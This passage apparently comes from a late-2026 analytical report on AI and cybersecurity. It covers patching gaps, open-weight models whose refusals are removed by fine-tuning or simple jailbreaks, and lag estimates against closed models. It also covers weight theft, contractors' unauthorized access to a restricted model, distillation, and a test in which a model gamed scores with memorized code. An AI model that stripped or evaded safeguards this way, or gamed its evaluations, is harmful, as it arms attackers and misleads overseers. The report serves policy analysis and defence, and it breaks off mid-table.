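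*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that this neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. Break-ins required skilled people at many steps. Those people were scarce, and some feared arrest, so a small company with poor security could expect attackers to spend their time elsewhere. The paper predicts that AI will make that gamble less reasonable in two ways.

The first is cost. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of extracting $50,000 from a small firm, so that an attempt is worth $5,000 on average. If it takes $8,000 of skilled labor, the attacker will leave the firm alone. If AI brings the cost down to $500, the attack becomes worthwhile, although the firm's computers are no more vulnerable than before. (These numbers are invented.)

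The second is speed. The paper cites a 2017 finding that turning a vulnerability into a working exploit took about three weeks on average. A firm that installs a patch 14 days after its release is safe from an attacker who starts on the release date and needs 21 days. If AI shortens the attacker's work to one day, the same firm is exposed for 13 days. A firm that takes 60 days was already exposed for 39 and is now exposed for 59. The firm that used to patch in time no longer does, which is why the paper warns that catching up with *today's* best defenders won't be enough.

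These firms may also have too little reason to improve. When attackers steal a company's customer records, the customers bear much of the harm, and the company is rarely liable for it. The paper finds that companies tend to raise their security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast from 2025, and its evidence on slow patching is indirect, since a business with no written policy may still get updates automatically and one with a policy may ignore it. The paper also doesn't show that break-ins at such organizations have risen. AI could help some of them too, by watching their networks at night or explaining an old system that nobody on the staff understands. But they would have to buy it and act on what it found, and they have been slow to do either.

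### Proposed remedies

**Emergency access for responders** would address the refusals Hugging Face met. An AI provider could lift some of its filters for an organization under attack, for a few days and only for investigation. Helping someone read a record of attack commands is less dangerous than helping them write a new exploit, so the provider could allow the first and still refuse the second.

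The main difficulty is verifying who is asking for access. An intruder with a company's stolen credentials could pose as its security team, and the agents at Hugging Face had stolen credentials. The provider would have to verify contacts before an attack, using something an intruder can't copy, such as the physical security keys that OpenAI already requires of individual users in its vetted program. Small organizations are unlikely to register for an emergency they don't expect, so it may be more practical to approve the firms that respond to incidents for many clients.

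Emergency access would also still send the attack record, including the credentials in it, outside the organization. A self-hosted model avoids this, and responders can't lose access to it in the middle of an investigation, but someone has to pay for the hardware and know how to run it. Organizations could use both, with the self-hosted model as the fallback. Either could soon yield useful data, since providers could publish how often they blocked verified responders and how quickly they granted exemptions.

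**Funding for maintainers** would help with checking and patching. Companies that depend on curl could pay for more of its maintainers' time, as some already do by buying support. But the funding would take a while to help, because a newcomer has to learn the code before judging whether an odd crash is a vulnerability. Some of the money could also go toward handling a flood of minor reports that should never have reached the project.

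The organizations that find the flaws can reduce this burden. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without review by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them that way. This gets flaws to maintainers sooner but leaves the checking to them. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it. It says that projects have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's 5,087. The comparison is loose, because KIberblick covers only 15 projects and is describing its own product, but a finder that also supplies a short report and a tested patch asks less of a volunteer.

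**Gold Eagle** is a US government clearinghouse that collects reports of vulnerabilities found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to those who can fix them. The White House launched it in July 2026. The Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War manage it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that takes in reports, The Record reported. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software to screen and organize the reports, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

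A clearinghouse could spare maintainers a lot of repeated work. If five companies find the same flaw with similar models, it can merge their reports into one, and it can send the serious flaws first. This depends on companies choosing to share what they find. Experts quoted in GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* said that success would depend on whether industry trusts the system. A large collection of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target for spies, and some foreign developers may not want to report flaws to a body that the US military helps to run.

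K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), another law firm's summary, pointed to a more immediate weakness, which is that the main legal protections for companies that share such information were authorized only until September 30, 2026, two months after the launch. The firm also saw signs of an early focus on finance, where many institutions already have security staff. Gold Eagle could still help smaller organizations if it gets flaws in shared software repaired sooner. But it sorts and passes on reports, so overloaded projects would still need people to write the patches.

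Installing patches takes a different kind of help. A company that runs software for its customers, such as an email provider, can patch it for all of them at once, so a small organization that moves to such services has less to maintain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that customers benefit from this but notes that many also run custom software and equipment of their own. If a hospital's scanner depends on an operating system that no longer gets updates, the hospital has to replace the scanner or cut it off from the network, no matter which AI model the hospital can use.

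## Open-weight models and removable safeguards

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. Less than five months later, in August, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which let anyone download a model nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3 for Anthropic and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it can build complete exploits without human help.

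Access to a closed model grows as its provider accepts more customers, but an open-weight model is available from the day of release to everyone, including the Chinese firms that Anthropic won't serve and the criminals whose accounts it has closed.

The release ends a head start only up to the open model's level of skill. In August, OpenAI's vetted customers already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, which gave them a new lead. A business that had never qualified for early access got GLM-5.3 on the same day as its attackers.

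### Why the safeguards come off

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the refusals its developer trained into it, but doesn't have to run the filters that providers put around closed models.

The refusals are learned behavior, stored in the same parameters as the model's knowledge of software. Further training changes those parameters. Companies use it to adapt a downloaded model to their own work, and an attacker can use it to make the model stop refusing. The model can keep most of its skill because the training only has to change whether it refuses. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, far less than the cost of training such a model.

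Attackers may not need to retrain an open-weight model to get past its safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models.

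CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that Z.ai released in June, two months before GLM-5.3. The US testers gave the model 30 openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, both with and without a publicly known trick for getting around refusals. But it refused none of the ten technical tasks that involved building an exploit and didn't mention a crime. An attacker could therefore get help from the original model by leaving out the motive.

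Commey assumed, as an example, that safeguards on open weights would prevent 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. That looks optimistic for GLM-5.3. It may be close for people who give up at the first refusal, since the bypass rates come from testers who were trying to defeat the safeguards.

### What the UK AI Security Institute measured in July 2026

The open-weight lag is how many months ago the best closed models first matched the performance of today's best open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it in two ways, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports the results for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

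The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or figuring out how an unfamiliar program works. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge to more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

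AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The open-weight models did worse here. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models for hacking even when new.

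AISI couldn't tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they couldn't keep a long plan going. It also has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence. But a real break-in is usually more like the long attack than a single short task, so the larger gap may matter more to defenders.

Together, the two tests show GLM-5.2 lagging closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it couldn't predict from this result whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

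### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the attack in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it access to them.

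The models differed more at developing exploits. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent. But it never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws.

GLM-5.3 went further a few weeks later. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's tests, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be chance. On a separate test of 100 tasks in other open-source programs, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 percent and Mythos Preview in 6 percent, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. An open-weight model had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits within five months of the Glasswing launch.

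GLM-5.3 was further behind on attacks with many dependent stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 such scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

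Some test scores may exaggerate what the model can do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes an Irregular test in which researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs they examined, code that the model remembered from training had contributed to the answer. Remembering the original code helps much less with finding real undiscovered flaws, because those flaws are already in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the problem affects absolute scores more clearly than open models' lag behind closed ones.

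### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI combines many security tests into one index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses the index to estimate how far behind GLM-5.3 was in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores behind the estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171.

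| Source and measure | Open-weight model | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, combined cyber score | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US standards agency NIST, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | Leading US models | About 4 months |
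| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows give different lags for the same model, and most of the difference probably comes from the choice of end date. Barry counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3 came out. If he had counted back from its August release, the same index scores would give a lag of four to five months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect with an index of general ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, it was 64 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag at release is the better guide to how long a head start lasted. The later figure measures how old the best downloadable capability is, and it grows until somebody publishes the weights of a stronger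 model.

The estimates also depend on which closed models are counted. Raschka includes only models the public could use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A defender who gets access before public release has a longer head start than such estimates show. For example, Glasswing's launch partners were using Mythos Preview in March, before Anthropic announced the program.

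How far open-weight models lag in general ability is a poor guide to how far they lag in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, which is less than Barry's figure for cybersecurity. CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind in overall ability but only four in cybersecurity.

Some of these figures also rest on little data. The combined cyber score for Kimi K3 came from ExploitBench alone, and Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on Epoch AI's index come from only a few tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means little.

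### Why the lag is not an attacker's timetable

A six-month lag means that open-weight models took six months to match a given skill of the strongest closed models. Once an open-weight model with that skill is out, an attacker may need only days to use it on a new flaw, so a company may have much less than six months to prepare.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, publishes changes to the browser's code before the new version reaches users. The researchers gave the model the published fixes and up to 48 hours to attack the version people were still using. It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. An attacker could read files on a user's computer just by getting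 the user to open a web page.

The fixes gave GLM-5.3 a starting point, but Firefox has several layers of protection. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on October 27, and they expect similar attacks to be harder now. GLM-5.3 also failed to break into Google Chrome, despite a comparable effort. The result shows that a browser maker with weekly updates can be too slow, but not that an attacker can turn any published fix into an exploit.

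The chosen firms' public fixes create a difficulty for programs such as Glasswing, because someone with a weaker model can learn from them. Understanding a fix is usually easier than finding the original flaw.

The lag can also understate how long an attacker needs, because someone who downloads a model still has to get it running, prepare the attack and reach victims. In the Firefox case, the attacker would have to persuade people to visit a malicious page. The researchers spent far more on building a realistic test environment than on each later attack, although a criminal might be able to skip some of that work.

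Many attackers don't need new exploits. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argued in September that opportunistic criminals do well enough with flaws that are years old, and saw no increase yet in their use of zero-days. For these criminals, AI that writes better scam messages may matter more than AI that can break into a browser. Models good enough to write those messages were available to download long before GLM-5.3, so the cyber lag is a poor guide to when such attackers benefit.

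### How much a few months can contain

A four-month lag helps defenders more when closed models are improving quickly. AISI's results on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, indicate roughly how quickly they improved in 2026.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger protections than AISI's earlier networks, including The Last Ones, and unlike them has no weak path planted for the model to find.

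OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every attempt to solve the network. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates GPT-6 Astra's release to September 3, so OpenAI's public models made this improvement in about two months. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster, taking 15.4 hours for a typical successful run, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

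Short tasks had given little hint of such a large change. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two OpenAI models on individual skills:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: simulated network attack tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| AISI: Zero Energy | No attempts solved | All 11 finished runs solved |

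This may be partly because small gains in reliability compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 94 percent of the time completes the attack 16 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the attack 74 percent of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough picture. AISI also saw models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools, which was new in its simulated networks.

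This is a problem for estimates of the lag that rely on short tasks. An open-weight model could score only slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on such tasks and still fail completely against a well-secured network.

The result doesn't mean that the public can break into any company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A security team might have made a large difference, since GPT-6 Astra avoided detection only about half the time in Irregular's tests. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

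If open-weight models reach GPT-6 Astra's level after the same 4 to 7 months, people will be able to download that ability, without OpenAI's filters, between January and April 2027. This projection is based on a few past models, and the long-attack results suggest the later end is more likely. Until then, defenders with access to the closed models can search their own networks for the kind of route the Astra models found in Zero Energy.

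### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a short version of the defender-first window. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive license, and contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable security models.

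Two weeks is little time for repairs. In Commey's example, chosen defenders need about five months on average to put protection in place. At that rate, only about 9 percent would finish in two weeks. A partner could have found flaws in its own products during the delay, but would have struggled to write the patches and get customers to install them.

The delay may still have helped find problems with the safeguards, but any fixes weren't enough to stop Anthropic's testers a few weeks later. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. A longer delay would have given the partners more time, but it would also have kept the model from other defenders for longer.

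Z.ai argued for releasing the weights on the grounds that defenders need them. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote, calling for "an open shield." It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high-severity or critical, including some in the Linux kernel. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the flaws were fixed. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects.

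### The October wave

In October 2026, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions the PHP2Shell flaw and another in GitLab, which developers use to store and manage code. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to security incidents were under strain.

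AI probably contributed to the October wave. Models had become much better at finding flaws over the previous several months, and disclosures by the Glasswing firms had already roughly doubled since the spring. But there seems to be no public count of how many of the October flaws AI found, or how many were found with open-weight models. Lambert gives no figure for either, and calls his account of what was happening a best guess.

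More disclosures don't necessarily mean more attacks, and Lambert thinks more people and money were going into repairs. During the same weeks, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, and hackers were suspected of stealing billions. Lambert is wary of treating this as evidence about AI, because cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

A few weeks before the wave, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. The weights of GLM-5.3, which had reached a similar level, had already been public for over a month with little sign of a disaster. Lambert expected more incidents, but thought they would follow existing trends at a faster pace. He was responding to warnings like that of the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would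 be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview.

When Lambert revisited the argument on October 30, he largely stood by it but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. He still expected the industry to cope, though imperfectly, and saw open models as a source of balance.

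Lambert's original comparison has a weakness regardless of the October wave. GLM-5.3 appeared after the Glasswing firms had spent about five months looking for flaws, and Fasano and colleagues say that they and other partners had found more than 10,000. An open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have reached attackers before most of that work. A quiet September is therefore some evidence that the later release did no immediate, visible damage, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened in April. A month is also a short time to look for harm, since a data theft may go unnoticed for longer.

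The warnings of disaster aren't much better supported. If open weights at this level could quickly cripple essential services, some sign should have appeared by the end of October. The evidence so far fits a large, costly increase in defensive work, and nobody has measured how much open-weight models added to it.

### Blocked attackers and excluded defenders

For someone without vetted access, a weaker model that complies may be more useful than a stronger one that refuses. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. GLM-5.3 was weaker in several respects, but it refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. This helps criminals as well as honest researchers who fail an identity check.

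The case against open weights is strongest for attackers who would otherwise need a provider's permission. If they lose an account for malicious activity, they can now switch to an open-weight model that nobody can take away. They also leave fewer traces for a provider, which could otherwise warn victims and share what it learned about new methods. Attackers are clearly interested in open tools. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though open agent software can also run on a closed model.

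Closed providers also exclude many defenders, such as the independent researchers and Chinese companies that couldn't join Glasswing. These defenders can use GLM-5.3 without asking anyone. AISI adds that users can adapt an open-weight model to a specific task and count on it not changing. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face during a break-in, its staff could turn to GLM-5.2.

Whether attackers or excluded defenders gain more depends on how many of those defenders can fix the flaws a model finds. A router maker with its own engineers can search its code, patch it and send the update to every customer. A school can't do any of that, and a criminal can use GLM-5.3 to attack it the day the model is released. The school benefits only if its suppliers use the same model, or a better one, and their patches reach the school before the criminal attacks.

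Developers can make this more likely without settling whether open weights are a good idea. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a security fix private until it is ready to ship, then moving it from test versions to ordinary users faster. They also advise against publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. Open-source projects will find it hard to keep fixes private because they do much of their work in public. curl has just started handling its minor flaws in public to spread the workload.

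## Stolen, leaked and copied models

Z.ai chose to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, but people can get around the limits on a closed model without its developer's consent. They can steal the weights, or get them from someone who had permission to hold them. They can use the hosted service through a false or borrowed account. They can also train another model on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation.

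| Route | Who can do it | What they get | Will the developer notice? | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | Mostly states and skilled criminal groups | The whole model | Possibly not | No |
| Leaking the weights | Staff or partners who can copy them | The whole model, for anyone the leaker shares it with | Yes, if the leak is public | No |
| Using the service without permission | Anyone with a stolen key or false identity | Answers, usually through the provider's filters | Often, but sometimes late | Yes, by closing the account |
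| Distillation | Mostly AI companies | A separate, usually weaker model | Often, from unusual traffic | Only by stopping further copying |

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights can remove its safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Running the model still takes expensive hardware, which is one reason to worry more about states than about ordinary criminals. The copy also becomes outdated when the developer trains a better model, and the thief then has to break in again to keep up.

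No developer seems to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a state that stole weights would have good reason to hide it.

In the 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes, estimated which kinds of attackers could carry out each one. Their five security levels describe whom a system could probably stop:

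- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional attackers who put only moderate effort into this target.
- **Level 3:** organized cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **Level 4:** most routine operations by the most capable states.
- **Level 5:** most operations by those states when the weights are a top priority.

Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog review of the company's own assessment. The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown flaws. Anthropic doesn't claim to be near the top of RAND's scale, and these protections are roughly level 3, or a little lower because of the insiders.

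Anthropic also says that no other frontier developer could stop such states. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' security, so this claim is weaker evidence than its admission about itself. But level 5 is a new goal for the industry, since the first version of a detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out only in 2026.

To protect its models from theft, Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, an intruder with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 27 minutes. A limit of 10 megabits per second would stretch this to more than 18 days, giving staff much longer to notice. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to the weights. It lists ten such controls but has withheld the known weaknesses of six, so outsiders can't judge how well they work together.

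The four routes are partial substitutes. Anthropic expects weight theft to become more attractive as stricter identity checks and defenses against distillation make the other routes harder.

### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026, AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed the researchers had reached meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages. Anthropic said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

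The intrusion therefore doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights, which have extra controls around them. It is more relevant to the theft of know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains that the methods behind AI models are harder to contain than weights, because they exist in documents, messages and people's memories, and a brief conversation can pass some of them on. Meeting notes and Slack messages could plausibly contain such know-how, although nobody has said that Cathedral found any. A thief with only the know-how would still have to train a model, so defenders would keep more of their head start than if the thief had taken the weights.

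### Leaks by people with permission

The best-known leak of model weights involved Meta's LLaMA language models. Meta announced them on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

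LLaMA was far too weak to matter much for hacking, but its leak shows why a developer can notice a public leak at once and still be unable to reverse it. Attackers and defenders also got the models at the same time. A public leak affects the balance between them much as an open-weight release does, except that the developer has had no chance to prepare safeguards or warn anyone.

Project Glasswing's members never hold the weights of Mythos Preview, so a careless or dishonest member could leak access to the model but not its weights. Only someone at Anthropic, or at a company whose data centers run the model, could leak the weights.

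### False and borrowed accounts

Outsiders got access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few people in a private online forum had been using it since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's online location from earlier leaked information about the company's practices. They had reportedly not used the model for attacks. This account relies on an unnamed source and documents that Bloomberg saw.

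In its August risk report, Anthropic confirmed what is probably the same incident. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use the model. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, which matches the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's report. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody accessed the weights.

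A developer can therefore end unauthorized use of a hosted model very quickly, but only after discovering it. In this case, the chosen defenders were supposed to have an exclusive head start, but a group of strangers had the same model from the first day. After an account is closed, its users also still have any exploits the model has already written for them.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. As a hypothetical example, if each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5 percent with 50 people and 95 percent with 3,000. Giving more defenders early access therefore increases the risk of leaks.

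Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had. He gave no evidence for this, and the forum's use of the hosted service doesn't show that any state has the weights.

Criminals also steal AI keys from paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of the ShinyHunters extortion group who took keys during several break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic says the criminal and state hackers it caught between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic can report only what it detected, but this is some evidence that attackers were not routinely getting access to the restricted models.

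A vetted defender's API key is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary customer's, because the provider has relaxed some of the filters for the defender's account. As a result, the programs that help defenders most also create the accounts that are most useful to steal.

Filters can also fail without anyone stealing a key. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not block requests from its human-feedback vendors, who employed about 50,000 people, from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging of what the filters flagged. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

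### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a company sends a closed model many prompts, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but most closed providers forbid competitors from distilling their models. A company that copies a model this way gets a separate, usually weaker model that it can run without the provider, but it doesn't get the original weights.

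In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude on a large scale:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
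| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |

The three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not have stood out. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for the same narrow kinds of prompts across many coordinated accounts. When it banned an account, another replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

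In a joint advisory in September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying US models and said that the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies said that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year, and that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in late July, so any such copying took only weeks.

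These are still allegations. TechInformed noted in February that none of the three laboratories had responded, and TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied earlier accusations. Anthropic traced accounts through network addresses, payment methods and other records, and says some of the evidence matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it. The agencies' document is less careful in places. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025.

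It is also unclear how much the copying improved these companies' models. The agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy, but the number of exchanges only shows how much data the companies collected. Anthropic ran a smaller test by training base models on Claude's transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's defenses, which replace some of Claude's visible reasoning with shorter paraphrases, clearly reduced how much the copies improved at coding and hacking, which suggests that unprotected transcripts do pass on some hacking skill. Anthropic describes the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get around them.

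Someone who copies a model by training on its answers can easily drop its safeguards by leaving out the refusals, but can't copy answers that the provider blocks. Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but stronger filters, so Moonshot would have seen much of the model's coding skill and little of its ability to build exploits. Kimi K3 failed to take full control in the Chrome exploit test, which fits this explanation, although Moonshot's own training choices could also account for the failure.

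The effect on defenders depends on what the copier does with the model. If it publishes the weights, attackers and defenders both get them and the open-weight lag shrinks. If it gives the model only to its government, that government gains and everyone else's access stays the same.

Measures against distillation can also hurt defenders. Copiers often abuse education, startup and security-research accounts, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on them, and honest security researchers now have to pass those checks too. The three agencies also advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected copiers. If a provider wrongly suspects a security team, the team could get worse advice without knowing it, perhaps while deciding whether a patch works.

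### When nobody knows about the theft

Under a defender-first policy, a secret theft can leave ordinary defenders worse off than a public leak, because the thief gets the stronger model and those defenders don't. In the earlier example of a system with 100 flaws, suppose people with the restricted model find 80 percent of the flaws and people without it find 30 percent. The table shows the average number of flaws that the attacker finds but the defender misses.

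| Situation | Chosen defender | Excluded defender |
|---|---|---|
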